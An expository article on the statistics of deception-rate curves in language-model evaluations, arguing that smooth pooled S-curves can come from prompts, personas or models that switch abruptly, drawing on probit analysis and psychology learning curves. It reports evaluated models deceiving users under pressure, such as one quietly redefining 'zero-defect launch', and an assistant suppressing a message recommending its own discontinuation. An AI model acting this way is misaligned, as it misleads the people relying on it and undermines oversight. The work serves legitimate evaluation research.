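# Smooth Deception-Rate Curves from All-or-Nothing Responders: Mixtures of Samples, Personas and Prompts

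## Deception-rate curves and the units they average over

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give people a false or misleading account of the information they have. Researchers study this by placing a model in a staged situation where a misleading answer would serve some goal and running it many times. The deception rate is the share of runs in which the model misleads. Many experiments also vary something that might provoke deception, such as a threat, a bonus or a firmer instruction to hit a target. A deception-rate curve plots the rate against the strength of the provocation. If the rate starts near zero, climbs, and levels off near 100%, the curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid.

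Each point on a deception-rate curve is an average over many runs, and usually over many prompts and models too. This average can change smoothly even if nothing being averaged does, so a smooth S-shaped curve may, but need not, mean that the model becomes steadily more willing to deceive as the pressure increases.

### From a scenario to a rate

In an invented experiment, an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a database or an email account) works for a software company. The database shows quarterly sales of 4.1 million dollars against a target of 5 million. A manager asks the agent to write the sales paragraph of a report to investors. The agent can honestly report the shortfall, or it can deceive investors, for example by writing that the company met its target or by counting unsigned contracts as sales without saying so.

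The experimenters write eleven versions of the manager's message. Level 0 is a bare request. At level 5 the manager adds that the team's bonuses depend on a good quarter, and at level 10 that missing the target will close the department and end the agent's deployment. The level of this manipulated variable is the *dose*. The *context* is everything else the model receives: the company and its figures, the wording of the request, the tools, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come before any conversation).

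The experimenters run the model fifty times at each dose. The input is the same each time, but the outputs differ because the model chooses each successive piece of text at random, according to a set of probabilities. Each output is one *sample*. A judge, usually a second language model using written criteria, labels each sample as deceptive or not. If 15 of the 50 samples at level 4 are deceptive, the deception rate at that level is 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

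Real experiments have the same parts. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built eleven environments for the UK AI Security Institute, each with an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", which includes deception but is broader. In one, an assistant selects the workplace messages that a chief executive should see, and a judge checks whether it suppressed a message that recommends discontinuing it. The team varied twelve features of these environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

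Two curves with the same axis labels may count different things, because whether a response is labelled deceptive depends on what the judge looks for. Some researchers require a gap between what the model recognised and what it told the user. Others use a looser criterion. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models a dilemma with an honest and a deceptive option and recorded which one they recommended, so their rate measures advice rather than conduct.

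### What a rate averages over

The eleven rates from the sales experiment, all from one model in one fixed context, form a *per-context curve*. Few publications measure only one. The result from a single wording might be a fluke, so experimenters also test *prompt variants*, which reword the manager's request in ways that should make no difference. A sales report might also be a special case, so they add other scenarios, such as a laboratory reporting a failed trial or an engineer reporting test results. They then repeat all of these tests with several models.

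The data now have a nested structure: samples sit inside prompt variants, prompt variants inside scenarios, and the whole set recurs for every model. The dose cuts across all of it, since the experimenters rewrite every prompt at every dose. A published rate averages over some or all of these levels. Averaging over several contexts, personas or models produces a *pooled curve*. With *n* equally weighted contexts and one model, and with *pᵢ(d)* for the probability that the model deceives in context *i* at dose *d*, the pooled curve is

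P(d) = (p₁(d) + p₂(d) + … + pₙ(d)) / n

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes nearly the same hierarchy for agents that succeed or fail at tasks, and gives a small example of the information lost by averaging. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. The first task makes up three quarters of the workload, so the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. This figure is correct, but the agent doesn't succeed 35% of the time on either task. More runs make the estimate of the overall rate more precise, but they reveal the two separate rates only if someone records the results for each task separately.

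The choice of contexts also matters. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, and had to modify them until some appeared. As a precaution, they tested each change on randomly chosen configurations and models, but in general, scenarios in which a model never deceives at any tested dose still tend to drop out of an experiment before anyone plots a curve.

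Samples can also vary by *persona*, a character or pattern of behaviour that the model may enact in a given output and that nobody sets in the experimental design. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then meet. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as a set of lasting traits, values and style that, together with the situation, predicts behaviour. If the sales agent sometimes writes as a careful accountant and sometimes as an eager salesman, fifty samples from one unchanged prompt mix two personas, and even the per-context curve averages over them.

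### Two published examples

In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on software-engineering requests. They made two kinds of task from each of 60 base scenarios. In the active kind, the user demands something impossible, such as proof from a handful of tests that a program has no defects, but does not ask for a lie. The model writes its reasoning and its answer separately, and a judge, the language model Kimi-K2.6, labels the response deceptive if the model recognises the problem in its reasoning but presents the demand as achievable in its answer. In the passive kind, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone. The judge agreed with the final human labels on 94 of 100 responses.

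Every task came in three conditions: neutral, reward (the user promises something good) and pressure (the user threatens bad consequences or insists on completion). Across all seven models, the active deception rate rose from 49.88% under neutral to 55.60% under reward and 68.45% under pressure. The passive rate hardly moved, at 64.29%, 62.62% and 65.24%. The individual models look quite different from the steady response to inducement that the average active rates suggest.

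| Active deception rate (%) | Neutral | Reward | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 90.8 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5 | 49.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8 | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| All seven models | 49.9 | 55.6 | 68.5 |

No model's deception rate in the neutral condition is within twelve points of the average. GPT-5.5's rate rises from 2.50% in the neutral condition to 55.00% under pressure, which accounts for about 40% of the rise in the overall rate. Claude-Opus-4.8 barely deceives in any condition, and GLM-5.2 deceives less when the user offers a reward. The pooled figures describe the seven models well enough as a group, but they are a poor guide to any single model.

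The second example has more dose levels. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a consulting project of 14 linked tasks. One model does the work, a second supervises, and a third reads the whole record afterwards and flags deception. Events interrupt the project at low, medium, high or critical pressure. One event resembles the sales scenario. At the low level, a sales team would prefer to highlight stronger figures, while a compliance team suggests adding notes on method. At the critical level, the sales team urgently demands aggressive claims to save a pilot worth 2 million dollars, the compliance team insists on blocking the material, and deadlock will mean a revenue crisis.

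DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate was 0.207, 0.356, 0.380 and 0.478 from the low level to the critical level. GPT-4o's was 0.458, 0.582, 0.647 and 0.506. Each figure averages over the successive interactions in a project, over tasks and events of different kinds, and over repeated runs. The standard errors are large, up to 0.152 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues examined GPT-4o's drop at the critical level and found that the model tended to respond there with an explicit statement about being honest and reliable, which could explain the drop. But the drop is smaller than its standard error, roughly 0.17 if the two figures are independent, so it may be due to chance.

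### Why a few conditions do not make a curve

The neutral, reward and pressure conditions differ in kind rather than in the amount of one variable, since a promised bonus is not a weaker form of threat. Liu and colleagues note that their reward and pressure prompts each combine several cues, so they interpret the effects only for each condition as a whole. A line joining the three rates would look like a curve, but its horizontal axis would not represent any variable.

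Two conditions can't show the shape of a deception-rate curve, even when their order is clear. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, compared neutral and induced versions of 1,532 task instances across nine models. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3.09% in the neutral version to 99.64% in the induced one. The rise could have been a sudden jump or a gentle slope, because the study tested nothing in between. Collecting more samples doesn't solve this if the factors still take only a few values. In the 600,000 samples of Järviniemi and colleagues, five of the twelve factors take only two values and the threat to the AI takes three.

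Three or four ordered levels can reveal a change of direction. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studies how readily models give way to a user's opinion, and varies the user's stated confidence across three levels. The effect peaked at the middle level for one model, fell with each increase for another, and rose measurably with each increase for only one. Such data cannot show how abruptly a rise happens between two neighbouring levels. Whoever draws the plot also chooses the distance between ordered labels such as "high" and "critical", and stretching the axis changes the steepness of the line.

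Some studies use finer doses. Yuan and colleagues varied the price of honesty across up to six amounts, from 1,000 to 100,000 dollars, and found that the probability of an honest recommendation tends to fall as the price rises. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) plots deception scores against the size of a reasoning problem, *n*. Deceptive behaviour appears at *n* = 5 in the weaker model phi-4 and at *n* = 20 in three stronger models. An average over the four models would begin to rise at *n* = 5, even though only phi-4 had changed at that point.

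### Two readings of one S-shaped curve

Suppose the sales experiment has run properly, with eleven doses, forty contexts and many samples, and the pooled curve is a smooth S-shape that reaches 30% at level 4. What does that 30% consist of?

On one reading, the curve reflects a single gradual tendency. In each of the forty contexts, the model deceives in about 30 runs out of 100 at level 4, somewhat more at level 5, and so on. On the other reading, the model always deceives in twelve of the contexts at level 4 and never in the other twenty-eight, and the curve climbs because more contexts switch from never to always at each level.

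A *responder* is the unit whose reaction to the dose is being studied. It may be a context, as here, or a sample, a persona, a prompt variant, a scenario or a whole model. Its *threshold* is the dose at which it switches from not deceiving to deceiving. A *step responder* never deceives below its threshold and always does above it, while a *graded responder* becomes gradually more likely to deceive as the dose rises. Step responders with different thresholds can add up to a sigmoid, so the shape of the pooled curve does not show whether the responders are step, graded or a mixture of both. The same choice arises in other fields of testing. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) contrasts a graded family of models, with one state whose position changes with the dose, with a mixture family, with two states whose proportions change with the dose.

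If the tendency is gradual everywhere, easing the manager's pressure from level 5 to level 4 makes every deployment of the agent slightly safer. If the contexts are step responders, the same change stops the deception completely in a few deployments and has no effect on the rest, so it is useful to find out which deployments change. The readings also differ in what they imply about the model's *disposition*, its stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their aim as inferring such latent properties, for example a propensity for self-preservation, from changes in behaviour. A gradual curve in every context would be good evidence for one disposition that strengthens with pressure, whereas a spread of thresholds is at least as much evidence of differences between the contexts.

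GPT-5.5's deception rate under pressure was 55.00%, or 66 deceptive responses out of 120, with one response to each prompt from 60 active scenarios in two languages. This rate is consistent with every prompt having about a 55% chance of producing deception, but also with 66 prompts producing it every time and 54 never. Liu and colleagues describe one scenario in which the model admitted under neutral conditions that its tests could not prove the absence of defects, but under pressure quietly redefined "zero-defect launch" as something the tests could support. With only one response under each condition, we can't tell whether pressure switched the model from consistent honesty to consistent deception in this scenario or only made deception more likely.

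## How thresholds that differ produce a smooth curve

Suppose that ten versions of the manager's message in the sales experiment are all step responders, and that each switches exactly at its threshold. The thresholds are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The pooled deception rate is 0% at dose 1, which is below every threshold. It rises to 10% at dose 2, where one version switches, and to 20% at dose 3, where another does. It keeps rising with each dose until it reaches 100% at dose 8.

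| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that switch at this dose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled deception rate (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The pooled rate climbs slowly, then faster, then slowly again, although each prompt's own rate is always either 0% or 100%. The curve is S-shaped only because more prompts have thresholds near the centre of the range than near its ends, as the middle row shows. Evenly spaced thresholds would give a straight line. With a thousand prompts instead of ten, each switch would move the rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and the curve would look smooth.

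### The pooled curve as a distribution of thresholds

A step responder with threshold θ has a deception rate of 1 at every dose *d* ≥ θ and 0 at every lower dose. Averaging these ones and zeros gives the share of contexts whose threshold is at or below *d*, which is the cumulative distribution function of the thresholds. If there are many contexts and their thresholds have a density *f*, then

P(d) = share of contexts with θ ≤ d = ∫ f(t) dt, taken over all t up to d

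and the slope of the pooled curve at any dose is *f*(*d*), the density of thresholds there. The curve is steepest where thresholds are most crowded, and it crosses 50% at the median threshold. So anyone who already knows that the contexts are step responders can read the whole distribution of thresholds off the pooled curve.

Toxicologists worked with this result in the 1930s, with insects in place of prompts. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, wanted to explain why the share of animals that a poison kills nearly always forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the dose. He supposed that each animal has its own lethal dose, the smallest that will kill it, and that these doses follow a normal distribution. An experimenter usually can't measure one insect's lethal dose, because any given dose also kills every more susceptible insect in the batch. The experimenter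 sees only the cumulative share killed. Bliss therefore took the mortality curve to be "primarily descriptive of the variation in susceptibility between the individuals of a population".

His method reverses this reasoning, inferring the distribution of lethal doses from the share of beetles killed at each dose. If a fumigant kills 38 of 40 beetles, the dose exceeds the lethal doses of 95% of them, and under a normal distribution it must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the median. A dose that kills 20 of 40 lies at the median, so its figure is 0. Bliss added 5 to these figures to avoid negative numbers and called the results *probits*, here 6.645 and 5. If lethal doses are normally distributed, the probits fall on a straight line when plotted against dose, and a steeper line means less variation between the beetles. In most cases Bliss got a straight line only after replacing the dose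 with its logarithm. How an experimenter spaces levels of pressure can likewise determine whether the distribution of thresholds is normal or skewed.

Finney's textbook *Probit Analysis* (1952) traces the calculation back before Bliss to the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 studied how often a subject correctly judges which of two weights is heavier. Fechner calculated his proportions from repeated trials with a subject, whereas Bliss used the deaths of many insects. The same curve has therefore been used for both a graded responder and a population of step responders. Finney doesn't fully separate the two cases, since he gives each individual a definite tolerance but adds that it probably varies from one occasion to another.

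Thresholds may instead follow a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal. The pooled curve is then the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−β(d − μ))), where μ is the median threshold and β is the steepness, and the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), called the *logit*, rise in a straight line with the dose. Cramer, in *The early origins of the logit model*, credits Joseph Berkson with introducing this function into biological testing. The choice between probit and logit rarely matters in practice. Finney thought that distinguishing them would require a very large amount of data, and Wang (2024), in *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve*, fitted each to data generated from the other and found an almost perfect match. The logistic curve closest to a normal one with standard deviation σ has a steepness of about 1.70/σ.

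Wang also gives a reason to expect normally distributed thresholds, at least in living cells. Many separate influences add up to set a cell's threshold, and by the central limit theorem such a sum tends towards a normal distribution. The same might hold for prompts that differ in many small details of wording. It probably would not hold for four scenarios with very different stakes, whose thresholds could easily form clusters.

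### Contexts that respond gradually

Contexts may also respond gradually. Let the deception rate in a context be

p(d) = Φ((d − θ)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and *s* is the within-context width. The threshold θ is now the dose at which the rate in that context reaches 50%. The rate is about 16% one *s* below the threshold and 84% one *s* above it, and as *s* shrinks towards zero the curve turns into a step. Suppose too that thresholds vary between contexts, with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-context spread.

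To find the pooled curve, picture each run as a comparison between the dose and a hurdle. The hurdle is θ + *sZ*, where *Z* is a fresh standard normal number for every run, and the model deceives if the dose reaches it. This picture gives the right rate, because the probability that θ + *sZ* is at most *d* is exactly Φ((*d* − θ)/*s*). Now pick the context at random as well. Its threshold is μ + τ*W*, with *W* another standard normal number, independent of *Z*, so the hurdle becomes μ + τ*W* + *sZ*. The sum of independent normal variables is normal and its variance is the sum of their variances, here *s*² + τ². Therefore

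P(d) = Φ((d − μ)/√(s² + τ²))

The pooled curve has the same form as the curve for a single context but is wider. It depends on *s* and τ only through *s*² + τ², so any two populations with the same sum have the same pooled curve.

Two hypothetical populations both have μ = 5, but A has *s* = 0.2 and τ = 1, while B has *s* = 1.02 and τ = 0. The contexts in A switch abruptly at widely scattered doses, whereas those in B all have the same threshold and respond gradually. Their pooled widths are nearly equal, at √1.04 (about 1.0198) for A and 1.02 for B.

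| Deception rate (%) at dose | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, pooled | 2.5 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 97.5 |
| Population B, pooled | 2.5 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 97.5 |
| One context in A with θ = 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Any context in B | 2.5 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 97.5 |

At dose 4, the model misleads investors in about one in six runs in both populations. In B, every context has this rate. In A, roughly 77% of contexts have a rate below 10%, another 10% have a rate above 90%, and about 12% lie in between.

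Because the squares add, the larger component mostly determines the pooled width. Doubling *s* in population A from 0.2 to 0.4 would make each context's curve half as steep but increase the pooled width only from 1.02 to 1.08, a change few experiments could detect.

Bliss suspected that pooling had widened a curve in this way. H. H. Shepard and an earlier experimenter, Strand, had published data on the same insect and poison. Their median lethal doses agreed, but Shepard's beetles seemed to vary significantly more in susceptibility. Shepard had apparently combined the results of many experiments at each dose. Bliss calculated that if the stock's average susceptibility had drifted by 10 to 15% over the course of these experiments, the beetles at any one time might have been no more variable than Strand's. In the notation used here, *s* is the spread within one of Shepard's experiments, τ is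 the drift between them, and the published curve showed only their combined effect.

### The same effect in logistic regression

Researchers who study yes-or-no outcomes often use logistic regression, which makes the log-odds of the outcome a straight-line function of the dose. To let contexts differ, they add a *random intercept*, a number *u* that shifts the log-odds up or down by a fixed amount in each context:

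ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + βd + u

If *u* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the pooled curve is no longer exactly logistic, but it comes close to a logistic curve with the smaller slope

β/√(1 + 0.346σ²)

*Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) gives the constant as *c*², with *c* = 16√3/(15π). At σ = 2 the divisor is about 1.54, so a slope of 1 in every context becomes 0.65 in the pooled data.

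The formula follows from adding variances. *Detecting differentially methylated regions in bisulfite sequencing data using quasi-binomial mixed models* (2021) derives it by treating each logistic response as a comparison with random logistic noise. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1.70 approximates the noise's cumulative curve with an error of at most 0.0095. Adding the random intercept raises the total standard deviation from 1.70 to √(1.70² + σ²). Converting back to a logistic curve divides the original slope by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old, √(1 + σ²/1.70²), or about √(1 + 0.346σ²).

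An example with two contexts shows the flattening exactly. Raising the dose by one level takes the deception rate from 10% to 50% in the first context and from 50% to 90% in the second. The odds of deception grow ninefold in both, from 1/9 to 1 and from 1 to 9. The average rate rises from 30% to 70%, so the pooled odds grow only about 5.4-fold, from 3/7 to 7/3. Both figures are correct, but the pooled one describes neither context. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios *non-collapsibility*. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) explains that the pooled log odds ratio is closer to zero than the one within groups, even if the effect is identical in every group. Differences in percentage points do not have this problem, because the rate rises by 40 points in each context and on average.

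Another version of the slope formula has 3/π², about 0.304, in place of 0.346. The standard logistic distribution has variance π²/3, hence a standard deviation of 1.81, and 3/π² is what comes out if the approximating normal distribution has this same standard deviation instead of the 1.70 that fits the curve best. The version with 3/π² is also exact for one special distribution of the intercepts. Parzen, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data*, describe this *bridge distribution*, which Wang and Louis proposed in 2003. Its density is

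f(u) = sin(φπ) / (2π[cosh(φu) + cos(φπ)]), with φ between 0 and 1

The bridge distribution is symmetric, with tails heavier than a normal distribution's and lighter than a logistic distribution's. If the intercepts follow it, the pooled curve is exactly logistic, and its slope is φ times the slope within a context. The variance of the intercepts is σ² = (π²/3)(1/φ² − 1), so φ = 1/√(1 + 3σ²/π²). At σ = 2, the pooled slope is smaller than the slope within a context by a factor of 1.49, compared with 1.54 for normal intercepts.

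Moving a context's threshold by τ changes its log-odds by βτ, so σ equals βτ and the pooled slope is β/√(1 + 0.346β²τ²). With τ = 1, raising the contexts' slope from 10 to 100, which makes the model switch ten times as abruptly, raises the pooled slope only from 1.68 to 1.70. Once the contexts are steep compared with the spread of their thresholds, the pooled slope depends almost entirely on that spread.

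The midpoint of the curve is much more reliable. In the normal model the pooled rate is 50% at dose μ whatever the values of *s* and τ, and the same is true of the logistic model with symmetric intercepts. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, relied on this property when measuring how language models make more errors as a word-replacement task gets longer and has more rules. Because the spread in difficulty between requests changed with the load, Kutomanov stopped defining a model's capacity at a success rate of 95%, which would depend on that spread, and used 50% instead. The same caution applies to deception thresholds, since in population A the pooled rate reaches 95% at dose 6.7, whereas the typical context reaches it at 5.3.

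### Why the pooled curve cannot settle the question

These formulas assume particular distributions, but no pooled curve that rises from 0 to 1 can rule out step responders, whatever its shape.

To prove this, let P be any curve that never falls, starts from 0 at low doses and approaches 1 at high ones. (If P jumps, let it take the upper value at the jump.) Give each context a number *U*, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and set its threshold at the lowest dose for which P(*d*) is at least *U*. A context then deceives at dose *d* exactly when *U* ≤ P(*d*). Because *U* is uniform, the share of contexts that deceive is P(*d*), so this population of step responders has P as its pooled curve. A population of graded responders, each with P as its own curve, has the same pooled curve, and so does any mixture of the two populations.

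The argument also holds for a finite number of contexts. With forty, as in the sales experiment, one can place the thresholds at the doses where P reaches 1.25%, 3.75%, 6.25% and so on up to 98.75%. The pooled curve of these forty steps stays within 1.25 percentage points of P. That is about the sampling error in a pooled rate near 50% if the experimenters run each of forty graded contexts fifty times.

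More samples and finer doses do not help by themselves, because the proof already assumes that P is known exactly at every dose. *Marginalizable conditional model for clustered ordinal data* (2014) describes how the pooled curve, the curve within each group and the distribution of differences between groups are related. Any two of them determine the third. The pooled curve is only one of the three, so the researcher has to assume or measure another, for instance by running each context separately.

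Toxicologists have often assumed, without testing it, that each individual has a fixed lethal dose. Hoskins (1974), in *Use of the Dosage-Mortality Curve in Quantitative Estimation of Insecticide Resistance*, treats the slope of the probit line as a measure of how much a population varies, which is right if that assumption holds. Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, object that the same line would appear if all individuals were alike and each died by chance, with a probability that rises with the dose. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, describe the question as an ongoing debate.

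A single graded responder can also produce an S-shaped curve, with no variation between individuals. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, analyses a decision-maker who chooses between two actions, one of which becomes more rewarding as a stimulus grows stronger. Telling nearby levels of the stimulus apart takes effort. If all levels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of choosing the action that becomes more rewarding follows an S-shaped curve under any best strategy that responds to the stimulus, and higher payoffs make the curve steeper.

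### What a steep pooled curve does establish

Although contexts with steep curves can produce a pooled curve that rises slowly, contexts with mostly shallow curves can't produce one that rises very fast. In the normal model, this follows because *s* can't exceed √(*s*² + τ²). A more general argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming anything about the shape of any curve.

Suppose the pooled deception rate at dose 4 is 2%, and let *q* be the share of contexts with a rate above 10% at that dose. Those contexts contribute at least 0.10 × *q* to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 0.10 × *q* is at most 0.02, and *q* is at most 20%. This is a case of *Markov's inequality*: if non-negative quantities have mean *m*, the share that reach a level *a* is at most *m*/*a*.

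The same argument applies to honest responses at the top of the curve. If the pooled deception rate at dose 5 is 98%, at most 20% of contexts can have a rate below 90% there. Excluding these contexts and those with a rate above 10% at dose 4 leaves at least 60% of contexts, and in each of these the rate climbs from 10% or less at dose 4 to 90% or more at dose 5. Most contexts must therefore have curves about as steep as the average curve. Their thresholds must also lie close together, since their rates all climb between the same two doses.

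Average rates in real data are sometimes close enough to 0% or 100% for this to be useful. On the long tasks in *DECEPEVAL*, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3.09% in the neutral version to 99.64% in the induced one. If these figures are close to the true averages, at most 31% of the tasks had a rate of 10% or more in the neutral version, and at most 4% had a rate of 90% or less in the induced version. So in at least 65% of the tasks, the inducement raised the rate from below 10% to above 90%.

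The inequality implies that no more than a quarter of the prompts had a rate of 10% or above in the neutral condition of *SWE-DeceptionBench*, where GPT-5.5's active deception rate was 2.5%. Its rate under pressure was 55%, which is too near the middle of the scale for the inequality to place a useful limit on the share of prompts with intermediate rates. Even when the pooled rate is low, the inequality limits how many contexts can have high rates but not how high those rates can be. A pooled rate of 2% could come from a model that always deceives in two contexts out of a hundred and never deceives in the rest.

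### Staircases, plateaus and dips

Pooled curves don't always form a neat S, and we can learn something about the contexts from how a curve departs from that shape. The first row of the next table uses the original ten prompts, and each of the other three rows changes the set. In the second row, the thresholds form two clusters, at 2, 2, 3, 3 and at 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8. In the third, three of the original prompts, with thresholds 6, 7 and 8, don't produce deception at any dose. In the fourth, three of the original prompts, with thresholds 2, 3 and 4, produce honest reports again from dose 6 upwards.

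| Pooled deception rate (%) at dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten prompts | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Two clusters of thresholds | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Three prompts never deceive | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Three prompts revert at dose 6 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

Thresholds that fall in clusters produce a staircase. A flat stretch at 40% is more informative than a slope. If no context becomes less deceptive as the dose rises, a constant average means that every context is constant over that range, because no fall elsewhere could offset a rise in one. This doesn't show that the contexts are step responders, since the average would be 40% whether 40% of them were at 100% and the rest at 0%, or all of them were at 40%.

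A staircase easily disappears when groups are pooled. For two equally large groups of contexts with normal thresholds, the pooled curve has two separate steep parts only if the group means are more than two pooled widths apart, where the pooled width is √(*s*² + τ²) within each group. If the means are closer together, the pooled curve is a single smooth S, and a researcher who sees only that curve cannot tell that there are two groups.

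Plateaus below 100% arise if some contexts have no threshold within the tested range. The threshold model in Finney's textbook rules this out by assuming that a high enough dose always works. If Claude-Opus-4.8 did not deceive at any pressure while the other six models in *SWE-DeceptionBench* all reached 100%, the seven-model average would level off at 86%. A plateau can also appear because each context has its own ceiling, say at 70%, or because raising the nominal dose stops raising the effective one. In one insect experiment in *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, mortality levelled off at high toxin doses, possibly because the insects were reluctant to eat such toxic food. A threat so extreme that the model treats it as implausible might have a similar effect.

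The average over a fixed set of step responders cannot fall as the dose rises, because a step responder never returns to honesty at a higher dose. A fall too large to be chance means that the rate drops in at least some contexts, or that the experimenters averaged over different contexts at different doses. One simple possibility is a second threshold, above which the model becomes honest again. The pooled rate is then the share of contexts past their first threshold minus the share past their second. GPT-4o's lower rate at critical pressure in *LH-DECEPTION* would fit this pattern if it were more than chance.

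The absence of a dip is weaker evidence, because a pooled curve can rise at every dose even if the rate falls in many contexts, as long as the rises in the other contexts outweigh the falls. Similarly, offering a reward lowered GLM-5.2's rate but raised the seven-model average.

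## Smooth averages that hid abrupt individuals in psychology, biology and machine learning

Psychologists met the same problem in learning curves. They usually draw a learning curve by averaging a group's scores on each successive block of trials. The curve tends to climb gradually, which makes learning look gradual, but it would also climb gradually if each rat in a group mastered a maze suddenly, on a different day. Such rats are step responders, with the amount of practice as the dose.

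### Learning curves aligned at the moment of success

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 people learning to sort items into two categories over 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner guessed, with about 50% accuracy, until a randomly chosen block and then sorted almost perfectly. These switches were spread around block 50, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. Average accuracy rose smoothly, although no learner improved gradually.

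In 1953 the psychologist Hayes proposed a remedy, the *backward learning curve*. The researcher finds the block at which each learner first reaches a set score and then maintains it, labels that block 0, and averages across learners for each block before and after it. When Smith and Ell realigned their simulated data this way, the average curve showed a jump instead of a smooth climb.

Real people also improved abruptly. In one experiment, participants had to discover a rule for sorting striped patterns that varied in stripe width and angle. Their accuracy averaged 56% before block 0 and 97% after it, and 40 points of the rise came between two consecutive six-trial blocks. In a second experiment, which used rectangles, the averages were 55% and 96%.

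The alignment can exaggerate such a jump. The set score was five correct answers out of six. A block just before block 0 can't have a score that high, or block 0 would have come earlier, and a block just after it can't have a lower one. The alignment therefore excludes lucky blocks just before block 0 and unlucky blocks just after it. To measure this bias, Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner with known accuracies before and after the switch, and found almost no bias at the accuracies people had shown. All these simulated learners switched instantly, so the check confirms the size of the jump but doesn't rule out a quick climb. Smith and Ell tested for gradual learning more directly with ALCOVE, an influential model that learns through many small adjustments. They ran it with 8,960 combinations of settings, and it could not reproduce the human jump.

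Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) found that individual animals usually went from untrained to well-trained behaviour abruptly, often in a single step, while the group curves rose gradually. This pattern appeared in many standard experiments, including pigeons learning to peck for food, eyeblink conditioning in rabbits, rats in a plus-shaped maze and mice in a water maze. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that the group curve can't show how fast an animal learns, and recommended recording when each animal begins to respond.

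Plotting each animal separately may still hide abrupt learning. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) point out that researchers often average all of an animal's trials within a session, which hides any jump partway through. They also describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. The mice improved slowly and at different speeds on ordinary trials, but on occasional trials without water they could tell the tones apart much earlier, and this ability appeared quickly in all of them. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the rule fast and only gradually came to act on it. An individual's curve can therefore be truly gradual in one measure of behaviour and steep in another.

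### Which curves keep their form

Averaging doesn't distort every kind of curve. Estes (1956) classified functions by what happens to them when individuals with different parameters are averaged together.

Averaging preserves straight lines. If each learner's score is *a* + *bx* after *x* trials, the average is also a line, and its intercept and slope are the averages of the individual intercepts and slopes. The same is true of *a* + *b* ln *x*, and of any other sum of fixed functions of *x*, each multiplied by one of the individual's parameters.

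Other functions keep their form when averaged, but their parameters change meaning. For example, the average of the curves ln(*cx*) is ln(*Gx*), where *G* is the geometric mean of the individual values of *c*. Fitting this function to the group average gives the right kind of curve, but the fit estimates *G*, which is lower than the arithmetic mean of *c* whenever individuals differ in *c*.

Sidman pointed out in 1952 that averaging exponential curves with different rates produces a curve that is not exponential. Suppose one person forgets 10% of the remaining words on a list every day and another forgets 50%. On average, they remember 70% of the list after one day, 53% after two, 43% after three and 36% after four. The average falls by 30% on the first day but by only 16% on the fourth, although each person forgets at a constant rate. The faster forgetter soon remembers few words, so the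 average increasingly reflects the slower forgetter's rate.

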